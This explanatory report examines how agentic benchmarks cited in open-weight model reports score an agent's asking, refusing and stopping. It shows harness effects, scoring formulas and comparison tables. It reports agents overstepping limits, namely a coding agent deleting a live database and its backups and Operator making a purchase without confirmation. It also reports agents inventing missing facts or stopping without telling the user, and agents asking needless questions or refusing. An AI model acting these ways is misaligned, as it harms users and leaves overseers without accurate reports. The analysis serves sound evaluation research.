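# Agentic benchmarks in open-weight model reports and how they score asking, refusing and stopping

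## What an agent benchmark measures and what it means to check first

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests how well a language model does work that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or changing a customer's flight. Each task comes with a check, usually automatic, that determines whether the model succeeded. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it ends the run. A tool is any program the model may call, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's booking system.

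Reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lead with scores on agentic benchmarks. Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek are the best-known families of these models. The usual benchmarks include τ-bench (customer service, with a second language model playing the customer), BFCL (calling software functions), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real code), Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) and BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web). Readers can see from the scores how often a model finished the tasks, but it is much harder to see whether it did so by guessing at things it could have asked about.

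Checking first matters when an agent's tools act on real systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a test environment. The instruction did not confine the agent to that environment, and it deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

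### From instruction to score

A run begins when the model is given an instruction and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to look up a customer's bookings. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness, the program around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a closing message or the harness stops the run at a time or step limit.

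The harness does more than pass messages. It supplies standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request, it determines which tools exist, and it may hold each action until a person approves it. It also settles whether there is anybody to ask. In a harness with no channel to a user, a model can write a perfectly good question and get no answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests, makes the point that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together. (The guide has a separate name, evaluation harness, for the software that hands out the tasks and grades them.)

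After the run ends, the check gives it a numerical score. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying that the flight is booked, and the check looks for a reservation in the database. Final-state scoring judges a run only by what is true at its end, such as a database's contents or the tests that a program passes. It is fast and reproducible, and a confident closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic reasonably recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. But a question to the user is part of the path, so it affects a final-state score only if the answer changes the final state.

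In the simplest case, each run scores one or zero, and the published score is the average over all tasks, often with several runs per task. This average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds in one run out of three on every task scores 33%, the same as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Some benchmarks therefore also publish pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. An agent that passes 75% of single runs passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

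An average score also doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues object that a success rate treats a formatting error and a deleted file alike. Likewise, an agent gets a zero whether it cancels the wrong flight or asks which flight to cancel and never gets a reply.

A success rate also depends on what the check covers. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks with full instructions and with various pieces left vague or missing. When they left out the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to touch, agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions. When the check also covered the missing restrictions, the success rate for those runs was zero, which a report of the completion rate alone would not have shown. The agents were not disobeying, since nobody had told them about the restrictions.

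### The same kind of check in training

Developers turn a language model into an agent during post-training, the phase after its initial training on text. They commonly start with imitation, training the model to reproduce the steps in example runs collected from people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times, a check grades the attempts, and training makes the steps from successful attempts more likely. A training signal that depends only on whether the finished run passes an automatic check is called an outcome reward. It works much like a benchmark score, so it can leave the same things unmeasured.

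### Two bookings

A customer asks an airline's agent to "cancel my booking". The agent finds two bookings on the account, one of them non-refundable, and nothing in the message or the account shows which one the customer means. This task is underspecified, meaning its instructions leave out something needed to know what the user wants. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, uses a similar case in which a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" and the order history shows several shirts.

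The airline's agent can do four things:

1. Cancel one of the bookings on a guess. It might pick the refundable one, on the reasoning that a mistake there costs less.
2. Ask the customer which booking to cancel, and wait for the answer.
3. Refuse, on the ground that the airline's rules do not let it cancel a non-refundable booking.
4. Stop early, ending the run with both bookings still in place, with or without a word to the customer about it.

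In this report, an agent acts without checking when it relies on a guess about what the user wants, though it could have asked. An agent that reads the fare rules twice before cancelling a trip is still guessing if it hasn't asked which trip the customer wants to give up, because no database holds that answer. Huang and colleagues similarly count only explicit requests to the user (or to whoever controls the run) as clarification, and exclude an agent's checks on its own work.

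*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes replies that state an assumption and go ahead from replies that show no sign of noticing the missing information. In the failed runs that Chen and colleagues saw, some agents never noticed that a fact was missing, and others noticed and made it up. Stating an assumption is often good enough for a written report, because the reader can object and get a new version. It is much less useful when an agent cancels a flight, because the customer learns of the assumption only after the booking is gone.

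### When it is right not to carry on

An agent should ask when the answer would change what it does and it can't find the answer itself. The case for asking is stronger when the action is harder to undo. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorse roughly this standard. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), says Claude should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave and are not evidence of how the models actually behave.

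Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on their errands with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person the agent is serving. The agent completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user refused to reveal anything, and 78.1% when the prompt contained all the missing facts from the start. Their tasks also include questions that ask for approval rather than resolve an ambiguity. If the customer had named the non-refundable booking, the agent would know which one to cancel, but a good agent might still mention that the money will not come back and ask whether to go ahead.

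Asking questions also has drawbacks. If the customer had written "cancel my Friday flight" and had only one booking for Friday, asking which booking they meant would be a nuisance. Askell and colleagues list checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents are expected to fill in details on their own while keeping side effects under control. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software work, argues that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant material. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, a rate so high that users may have stopped reading them.

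A higher ask rate, the share of runs in which the agent asks the user at least one question, is not always better, because models can ask too much as well as too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with information removed, a language model judged the runs that contained questions. It flagged needless questions in 38% of those runs for GPT-5.2 and too little clarification in 31% for Google's Gemini models.

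An agent should refuse when a rule or a safety concern forbids the act. If the airline bars its agent from cancelling non-refundable bookings and the customer wants one cancelled, the agent should decline. It should also say openly that it is declining, which Askell and colleagues ask of Claude even when it doesn't give its reasons. In the example as it stands, though, refusing is a fault, because the rule covers only one booking, the customer may well have meant the other, and the agent refused without finding out which.

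Stopping early is right when the task cannot be done, for example because the booking system returns an error at every attempt or the flight has already left. The customer then needs a plain report that nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues also expect the agent to ask for a revised goal, as when the larger shirt is out of stock and the user might prefer a refund. Stopping is a fault when the agent doesn't tell the user it has stopped, or when one question would have removed the obstacle. Ji and colleagues found many such stops in their tests of coding agents. With the model Codex-5.1-mini in the open harness OpenCode, 25.7% of runs ended in an analysis, a plan or a rehearsal of the commands, with the job not done and no clear question to the user. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5% of runs for any model and harness they tried, which is unsurprising because the requests were harmless.

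### What a model can do and what it does unprompted

Suppose a tester adds a line to the harness's instructions telling the agent to ask the customer if a request is ambiguous. The agent now asks which booking to cancel. The tester then deletes the line and runs the task again, and the agent cancels the refundable booking without asking. The model can clearly check, but it guesses by default.

A default is what a model does when no instruction covers the matter. Askell and colleagues define the term similarly and add that the defaults that matter most are those a model shows under standing instructions that do not mention the behavior in question. Models usually work under such instructions. An airline's instructions, for example, may cover baggage and fares at length but omit customers with two bookings.

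Experiments that measure ability can look very much like experiments that measure defaults. Chen and colleagues adapted their prompts and worked examples to include talking to the user, so every agent they tested had been shown how to ask. The best score overall, 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the best for an open-weight model, 38.9% for GLM 5.1, therefore mostly reflect ability. That ability requires more than a willingness to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to a single reading of an unclear request. When prompted to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

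Models vary widely in how often they ask questions by default. Ji and colleagues gave agents 2,208 versions of routine software-operations requests, ranging from fully explicit to very vague, with no person approving individual actions. In the OpenCode harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs. On the same tasks and in the same harness, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and acted in 83.0%. Some of the requests were clear, so the right ask rate is well below 100%, but 1.7% seems far too low.

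The harness also affects how often a model asks by default. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs under OpenCode and in 31.8% under Codex, its own developer's harness. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions, though they did not test this. The harness matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it in a harness its developer never saw. The model then has only the caution it learned in training, without any that the developer's harness added.

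The main thing to check about an open-weight model is whether it asks the user for missing information before taking a step that depends on it. The test needs a task with a gap that only the user can fill, and a harness where the user can answer but no instruction tells the model to ask. If the model doesn't ask, the next thing to check is whether training toward the benchmarks in its report contributed to this.

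## Reading a model report: which benchmarks it puts first

A report on a new model can list dozens of benchmarks, but most readers will remember three or four. The headline benchmarks are those whose scores appear in the abstract, the first figure or the main results table, and they show what the developer wants people to judge the model by. Their prominence doesn't prove that the developer trained toward them, but they are the right place to start because developers have a reason to raise the scores they lead with.

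### Where the targets are

Some reports put agentic benchmarks first in their abstracts. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists four agent and coding scores before mathematics and science, starting with 66.1 on τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, also starts its scores with τ-bench, at 70.1%. The first figure in *GLM-4.5* shows only averages over 12 benchmarks, so readers have to go to the introduction to learn that the agent tests include BFCL and BrowseComp.

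Other abstracts contain no scores, which makes the first figure more important. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) names no benchmark in its abstract, but its first figure shows eight, including τ²-bench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and BrowseComp. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) is mostly about saving memory, but the first panel of the figure next to it shows only agentic benchmarks.

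The wording around the scores also indicates what the developer pictures as success. In the model card (the page published alongside the weights) for its July 2026 model *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI advertises long coding sessions "with minimal human oversight". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists "autonomous task completion" among the abilities its post-training was meant to improve. Both phrases suggest a job finished with nobody stepping in, though neither means that the model guesses.

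The main table is the fullest source and the easiest to misread. Before reading the scores, readers need to check the version number of each benchmark, the exact model named in each column, and who ran each test. Moonshot took the τ³-Banking scores on the Kimi K3 card from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so that row may reflect what an outside index includes more than what Moonshot was aiming for.

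Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which covers the newest model here, singles out Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its opening summary. The full benchmark table is easiest to find in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights. The last report in the set is *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026).

### Ten models in order of date

The table below gives percentage scores on the five benchmark families this report follows. The first two rows show whether the agent can reach a user during the run, and whether doing nothing or declining the request can ever be the right result. A dash means the place named in the second column has no score for that benchmark.

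| Model | Where the scores appear | τ-bench family | BFCL | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User present?** | | Yes, simulated | Scripted messages | No | No | No |
| **Can non-action be right?** | | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | First figure of *Kimi K2* | 37.3 (τ²) | – | 34.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Abstract and first figure of *Kimi K2* | 66.1 (τ²) | – | 65.8 | – | – |
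| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Abstract and introduction of *GLM-4.5* | 70.1 (τ) | 77.8 (v3) | 64.2 | 37.5 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Main table of *GLM-5* | 85.3 (τ²) | – | 73.1 | 39.3 (2.0) | 67.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Main table of *GLM-5* | 80.2 (τ²) | – | 76.8 | 50.8 (2.0) | 74.9 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Main table of *GLM-5* | 89.7 (τ²) | – | 77.8 | 56.2 (2.0) | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Main table of *DeepSeek-V4* | – | – | 80.6 | 67.9 (2.0) | 83.4 |
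| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Main table of Moonshot AI's card | 33.4 (τ³-Banking) | – | – | 88.3 (2.1) | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Main table of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | – | – | – | 90.6 (2.1), 31.2 (4.0) | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Main table, as reprinted by IT之家 | – | – | – | 65.7 (4.0) | 92.1 |

Three of these rows come from a competitor's figure or table. Moonshot published the Qwen3 scores, and Zhipu published those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, so these rows don't show which benchmarks the models' own developers put first. The BrowseComp scores in the rows from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K3 use a method for clearing or condensing the agent's history when it grows too long, which raises GLM-5's score from 62.0 to 75.9.

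The scores in a column can't be read as progress either, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is far harder than 2.1, and τ³-Banking is far harder than τ²-bench. Kimi K3 scored 33.4 on τ³-Banking, far below GLM-5's 89.7 on τ²-bench, but 33.4 was the highest of the six scores in its row, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.0.

### Did benchmarks with a user lose ground?

Moonshot's reports, the clearest series in the table, gave less prominence over time to benchmarks with a simulated customer. In 2025, the first score in Kimi K2's abstract came from one of these benchmarks. A year later, that benchmark's successor was one of 22 rows under the heading "Agentic" on the Kimi K3 card, and the Kimi K3.1 Pro table leaves it out. Neither of DeepSeek's two 2026 reports has τ-bench or BFCL in its main table. GLM-5 kept τ-bench in its first figure but dropped BFCL, which had been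 in the introduction to GLM-4.5.

Developers are more likely to have dropped the old tests because the scores no longer separated the models than because some of them rewarded restraint. SWE-bench Verified, which has no user and gives no credit for restraint, disappeared at about the same time as the tests that do. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the four models with a SWE-bench Verified score all fall between 80.2 and 80.8. The τ²-bench scores in GLM-5's table are more spread out, from 80.2 to 91.6, but they left little room for improvement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes standard benchmarks as increasingly saturated.

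When scores on SWE-bench Verified saturated, developers replaced it with harder coding tests. The Kimi K3 card has DeepSWE, FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, and Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.0 within the year. τ²-bench got only one harder successor, τ³-Banking, which appeared on one card and then disappeared. Saturation can't explain why τ³-Banking disappeared, since the best score on it was about one in three.

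Restraint earns credit again in one benchmark in the Kimi K3.1 Pro table, HANDBOOK.md, which has 65 office tasks that an agent must do under a long company policy. On its site, Surge AI gives the example of an expense over $5,000 that needs a manager's sign-off in a particular channel. An agent that pays it without the sign-off has broken the policy, so holding back can be correct. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 44.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 41.5 and GLM-5.3 at 20.8. This is encouraging evidence that the model can follow written approval rules, but weaker evidence of how it would handle the airline customer with two bookings, because no rule tells the agent to stop and ask in that case.

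IT之家 also reports a result from Agent Arena, a leaderboard built from people's real sessions with agents. It uses signals such as whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, and how often shell commands fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Because a real user is present, a wrong guess or a pointless question can lower the model's score. But the published signals don't distinguish between the two, and a user who doesn't notice a bad guess won't complain about it.

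The tables support a modest version of the claim. Tests with a simulated user no longer come first in Moonshot's reports and are missing from DeepSeek's 2026 reports. I wouldn't extend that to Qwen, because the table doesn't show which benchmarks Qwen itself chose. Some of the newer office benchmarks may also give credit for holding back, even if this isn't clear from their names.

### The same model in another harness

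The scores in one row of a benchmark table often come from different harnesses. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 row on the Kimi K3 card combines scores from four. Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code. For each of the other models, it took the best published score from any harness. Those scores came from Claude Code for GLM-5.2, Terminus 2 for the two Claude models and Codex for the two GPT models. This is fairly generous to the other models, but the top three scores are 88.8, 88.3 and 88.0, and differences that small mean very little when the harnesses differ.

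*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows how much a harness can matter. DeepSeek ran one model, with the same tasks and the same sampling settings, in eight harness configurations:

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
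| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek reads this as evidence that the model's abilities carry over well from one harness to another, which is fair, since it does respectably in all of them. However, the main table uses the highest figure for each benchmark. That is reasonable for DeepSWE, because mini-SWE is the official set-up. Still, the model's score of 74.2 is only 0.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, while the spread between harnesses is 8.7 points. Someone who runs the model in OpenCode can expect a score closer to 65.

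Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. *GLM-5*'s model card gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores in two harnesses. GLM-4.7 beats DeepSeek-V3.2 by 41.0 to 39.3 in Terminus 2, but loses by 32.8 to 46.4 in Claude Code. Zhipu also changed the time limit and some other settings, so the harness may not have caused the whole swing.

Kimi K3 seems less sensitive to the choice of harness. It scores 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code on Moonshot's in-house coding test, and its two DeepSWE scores are 67.5 and 67.3.

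These comparisons report only success rates. Ji and colleagues found that how often a model asks questions can also vary a lot between harnesses. For coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4's developers used an in-house harness with just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, so the model had no tool for asking anyone a question.

### Changes to the tasks

Footnotes sometimes show that the developer changed the test. For τ²-bench, *GLM-5*'s card mentions a small change to the prompt in two of the three domains, to stop the simulated customer from ending the conversation too soon. In the airline domain, Zhipu used corrections that Anthropic had proposed. Both changes seem like reasonable repairs to a faulty test, but they mean that GLM-5's score of 89.7 isn't directly comparable with a score from the unmodified version.

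The change to Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more relevant to asking. Zhipu made a "verified" version that clarifies some ambiguous instructions, and GLM-5's score rose from 56.2 to 60.7 in one harness and to 61.1 in the other. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar gain, from 67.9 to about 72.0. The benchmark has no user to ask, so an ambiguous instruction mainly adds luck to the score, and clarifying it tests command-line skill better. But in real use an agent should ask about such instructions, and the corrected score measures how well it does after the user has clarified them.

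### Maximum effort

Most of these scores come from running the model at its highest effort setting. Effort controls how much the model reasons before and between actions. Every Kimi K3 result on the card uses "max", which is also that model's default. DeepSeek's main tables use "max" too, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recommends it only for the hardest tasks and suggests moderate effort for everyday work.

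A model's effort setting can change its scores substantially. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to the maximum of 100 lifts its DeepSWE score from 66.0 to 74.2 and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 82.4 to 90.6, while producing about two and a half times as much output. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash improves from 53.5 to 73.2 on BrowseComp when its effort goes from "high" to "max".

According to DeepSeek, the effort setting controls how much the agent explores and verifies during a run. At a lower setting, a model may therefore check its own work less than it did at the setting used for the headline score. The effort curves don't measure whether it also asks the user fewer questions.

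### Reading the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores

Moonshot's headline claim is that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In DeepSeek's report, the column headed "K3", with a score of 12.6 on the same benchmark, is Kimi K3, the July model, not Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 31.2. The neighbouring column, with 37.9, is GLM-5.3, since DeepSeek's text gives that model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score as 88.2, which matches the figure in that column.

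The DeepSeek column in Moonshot's table is headed "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017", evidently a later version, and its score is 42.3, compared with 31.2 in the other table. Some of that gain may come from the way the test was run, because GLM-5.3 also rises, from 37.9 to 41.8, under the same name in both tables. The best comparison is therefore within Moonshot's table, where Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the newer DeepSeek version by about 23 points.

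Kimi K3 scored 12.6, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because two different companies published the scores. But most of the gain is probably real, since the GLM-5.3 scores in the same two tables differ by only about four points, far less than the 53-point gap between the Kimi models. Such a large improvement is a good reason to look closely at what the extra training rewarded.

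The same model can get very different scores in two reports that name the same benchmark. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Kimi K3 scores 30.8 on Moonshot's card and 46.7 in DeepSeek's report, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 29.7 and 45.8. Both companies used public tasks, and both models score about 16 points higher in DeepSeek's report, so the cause is more likely a different version of the benchmark or its scoring than the models themselves.

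### Refusals and fallbacks

One footnote on the Kimi K3 card deals with models that declined to act. Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's in-house coding test, has 80 tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity and safety. Moonshot AI discloses how often three competing models refused a task or hit a "fallback". The card doesn't define a fallback, but it appears to mean that a safeguard passed the task to a less capable model. (For a different benchmark, the card describes such tasks as "downgraded".)

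| Model | Score | Refusals | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.9 | 1 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.9 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 3 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 | 10 | not given |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing these counts, but it doesn't explain in the card how it scored the refused tasks. If each one got a zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's ten refusals lowered its score by up to 12.5 points, more than the 8.1 points by which it trails Kimi K3. Its score on the 70 tasks it attempted would then be about 74.1%.

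That doesn't put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Kimi K3, because Kimi K3's 72.9 covers all 80 tasks. If Kimi K3 solved all ten tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol refused, Kimi K3 scored about 69% on the other 70. If it failed all ten, it scored about 83%. The published figures can't show which model is better at the tasks that both attempted.

They also can't show whether the refusals were right. A low score is fair if the tasks were legitimate security work, but if some were dangerous, scoring refusals as zero ranks the careful model below one that went ahead.

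Fallbacks affect the score differently, because another model still does the work. Claude Fable 5 hit one on 13 of the 80 tasks, so its score of 76.9 partly measures that other model. The score is right for a customer, who would run into the same safeguards, but it probably understates what Claude Fable 5 can do alone. The problem is worse on SWE-Marathon, where Claude Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of tasks and scored 35.0 to Kimi K3's 42.0. Moonshot itself warns that the fallbacks may have lowered Claude Fable 5's score.

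The label had spread by October, when the Kimi K3.1 Pro table put "w/ fallback" in the column headings of all three closed models. One of them is GPT-6 Astra, which Kimi K3.1 Pro beats by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. How much of that lead reflects skill depends on how many tasks triggered a fallback, and the column heading alone doesn't give that number.

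## Working out what a score pays for asking, refusing and stopping

On the Kimi K3 card, GPT-5.6 Sol's ten refusals could have lowered its score by more than the gap between the two models. How a refusal, a question or an early stop affects the score depends on the benchmark's tasks, harness and scoring program. Reading the scoring program is the best way to check, because the official description may not match it. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) found such a mismatch in BFCL. Its task definitions call for a question when information is missing, but the scoring program skips the turn on which the model should ask.

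### Five questions for any benchmark

1. Are any tasks underspecified? If every instruction is complete, an agent gains nothing by asking, and its score can't show whether it would ask when it should.
2. Does anyone answer a question? Some benchmarks have a simulated user who can reply. BFCL's user is a fixed script that goes on to its next line whatever the agent asks, and many coding benchmarks have no user at all.
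3. Is non-action ever the correct result? It can be if some requests are ones the agent ought to decline or can't carry out.
4. Does a wrong act score lower than no act? Usually both get zero. An exception is *Calibration Is Not Control*, a 2026 study of when to step in during an agent's run, which subtracts 0.5 or 1 point for a wrong result in most of its tests.
5. Do turns or time run out? In WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, an agent that spends turns on checking may hit the step limit and get no credit, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt*.

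In the example of the customer with two bookings, suppose the benchmark's answer key requires one particular booking to be cancelled. Doing nothing is then always wrong. Whether asking scores better than guessing depends on the penalty for cancelling the wrong booking and on whether the customer replies.

### When a guess beats stopping

Let a right result score 1, a wrong one −λ and stopping 0, so that λ (lambda) is the penalty for a wrong act. An agent whose guess is right with probability p can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from acting. That is more than the zero it would get for stopping when

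p > λ/(1 + λ).

The airline's agent has nothing to go on, so its p is 0.5.

| Penalty λ | Acting pays when p is above | Expected score for guessing at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −4 |

If wrong actions carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than stopping. With a penalty of 3, the agent should cancel a booking only if it is more than 75% sure that cancelling is right.

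Some benchmarks add or deduct points for stopping. If a right result scores R, a wrong one W and stopping S, acting has a higher expected score than stopping when p, the probability of a right result, is greater than (S − W)/(R − W). A benchmark that gives 1 for a right result, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for stopping therefore has a threshold of 0.75, the same as one that gives 1 for a right result, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for stopping.

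The general formula also shows that a penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself reward caution. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models to ask for missing information, with separate rewards for the questions they ask along the way. On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and another question −2. The threshold is −0.5, so on that turn even a guess with no chance of being right scores better than asking again. This is a sensible way to stop endless questioning.

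Refusing scores the same as stopping unless the benchmark has tasks where refusing is right. If r is the probability that refusing is right and λ = 0, refusing has a higher expected score than acting when r is greater than p. If the airline's agent is 70% sure that the rules forbid a cancellation, cancelling has at most a 30% chance of being right, so the agent does better to refuse even though a wrong cancellation loses no points.

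A final-state check gives an explained refusal and a silent stop the same result, since both leave the database unchanged. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, scores them differently. It accepts refusals, clarifying questions and warnings about a problem, but fails an agent that holds back without saying anything, because the user then has nothing to act on. Kimi K2.5, for example, held back silently in 37.6% of the runs that called for restraint, and full credit for those runs would raise its combined score for acting and holding back by 24.1 points.

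### When a question beats a guess

Now keep λ at 0 and give the agent the option of asking. Let the customer answer with probability a, and let an answer lead to success with probability q. This is less than 1 because the customer may be unclear or the agent may misread the reply. Asking also has a cost, c, which stands for the turns and time it uses up. If an unanswered question ends the run, asking has an expected score of aq − c, so it beats guessing when

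aq − c > p.

Suppose p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and c = 0.05. (*Calibration Is Not Control* deducts the same 0.05 for handing a household task to an expert.) If the customer always answers, a is 1 and asking is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the customer never answers, a is 0 and asking is worth −0.05, which is worse than guessing and slightly worse than giving up. Asking breaks even with guessing when a = (p + c)/q, so the customer has to answer about 69% of the time.

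With a penalty for wrong acts, a failure after the customer's reply also loses points, so the expected score for asking is a(q − λ(1 − q)) − c. The table gives the expected scores in the two-bookings case.

| | Guess | Ask, customer answers | Ask, nobody answers | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 (λ = 3) | −1.00 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |

A penalty discourages guessing, but if nobody answers the agent's questions, its best alternative is to stop. So a benchmark designer who wants agents to ask questions also has to provide somebody to answer them.

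Some harnesses let the agent continue after an unanswered question, so it can still act on its guess. Asking is then worth aq + (1 − a)p − c. With no penalty, asking is worthwhile if the customer answers more than about 17% of the time.

The effect on a headline score is much smaller than these figures, because it depends on the share of tasks that are underspecified. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are like the two bookings and the customer always answers, an agent that asks in exactly those tasks gains 1.25 percentage points over one that guesses. An agent that can't tell which tasks are unclear and asks in all of them loses 0.05 each time. It outscores one that guesses only if more than a sixth of the tasks are underspecified, so a benchmark can reward well-chosen questions and still favor a model that never asks over one that always does.

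BFCL's multi-turn tests are a real case of a = 0. The agent can ask once on the skipped turn without penalty, but the script then supplies the missing detail whether or not it asked. If it asks again, for instance to confirm an order, it fails the task. When Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act and not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category.

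To see whether the model's decisions had improved, Liu and Han compared pairs of the same request, one complete and one with something missing. They averaged how often the model acted on the complete version and how often it held back on the incomplete one. A model that always acts or always asks scores 50. GPT-5.4's result changed by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Some of its gain in official score was deserved, since it acted more often on complete requests. But it also guessed more often when something was missing, which the official score didn't penalize.

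### The exam argument

The case of λ = 0 with nobody to ask is central to an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They try to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently despite so much work to prevent it. They attribute part of the problem to the initial training on text, which leads to some errors even if the text contains none. They attribute the other part to developers judging models by tests that, like school exams, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

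Their proof is short. Admitting ignorance always scores zero. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero, however unsure the model is. For example, a blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on such a test it has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gives partial credit.

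The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order.

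The paper also shows why a developer that reports accuracy as its main result might pass up a fix. The team had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 from 49% to 36%, but raised its score from 0.02 to 0.21 when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer.

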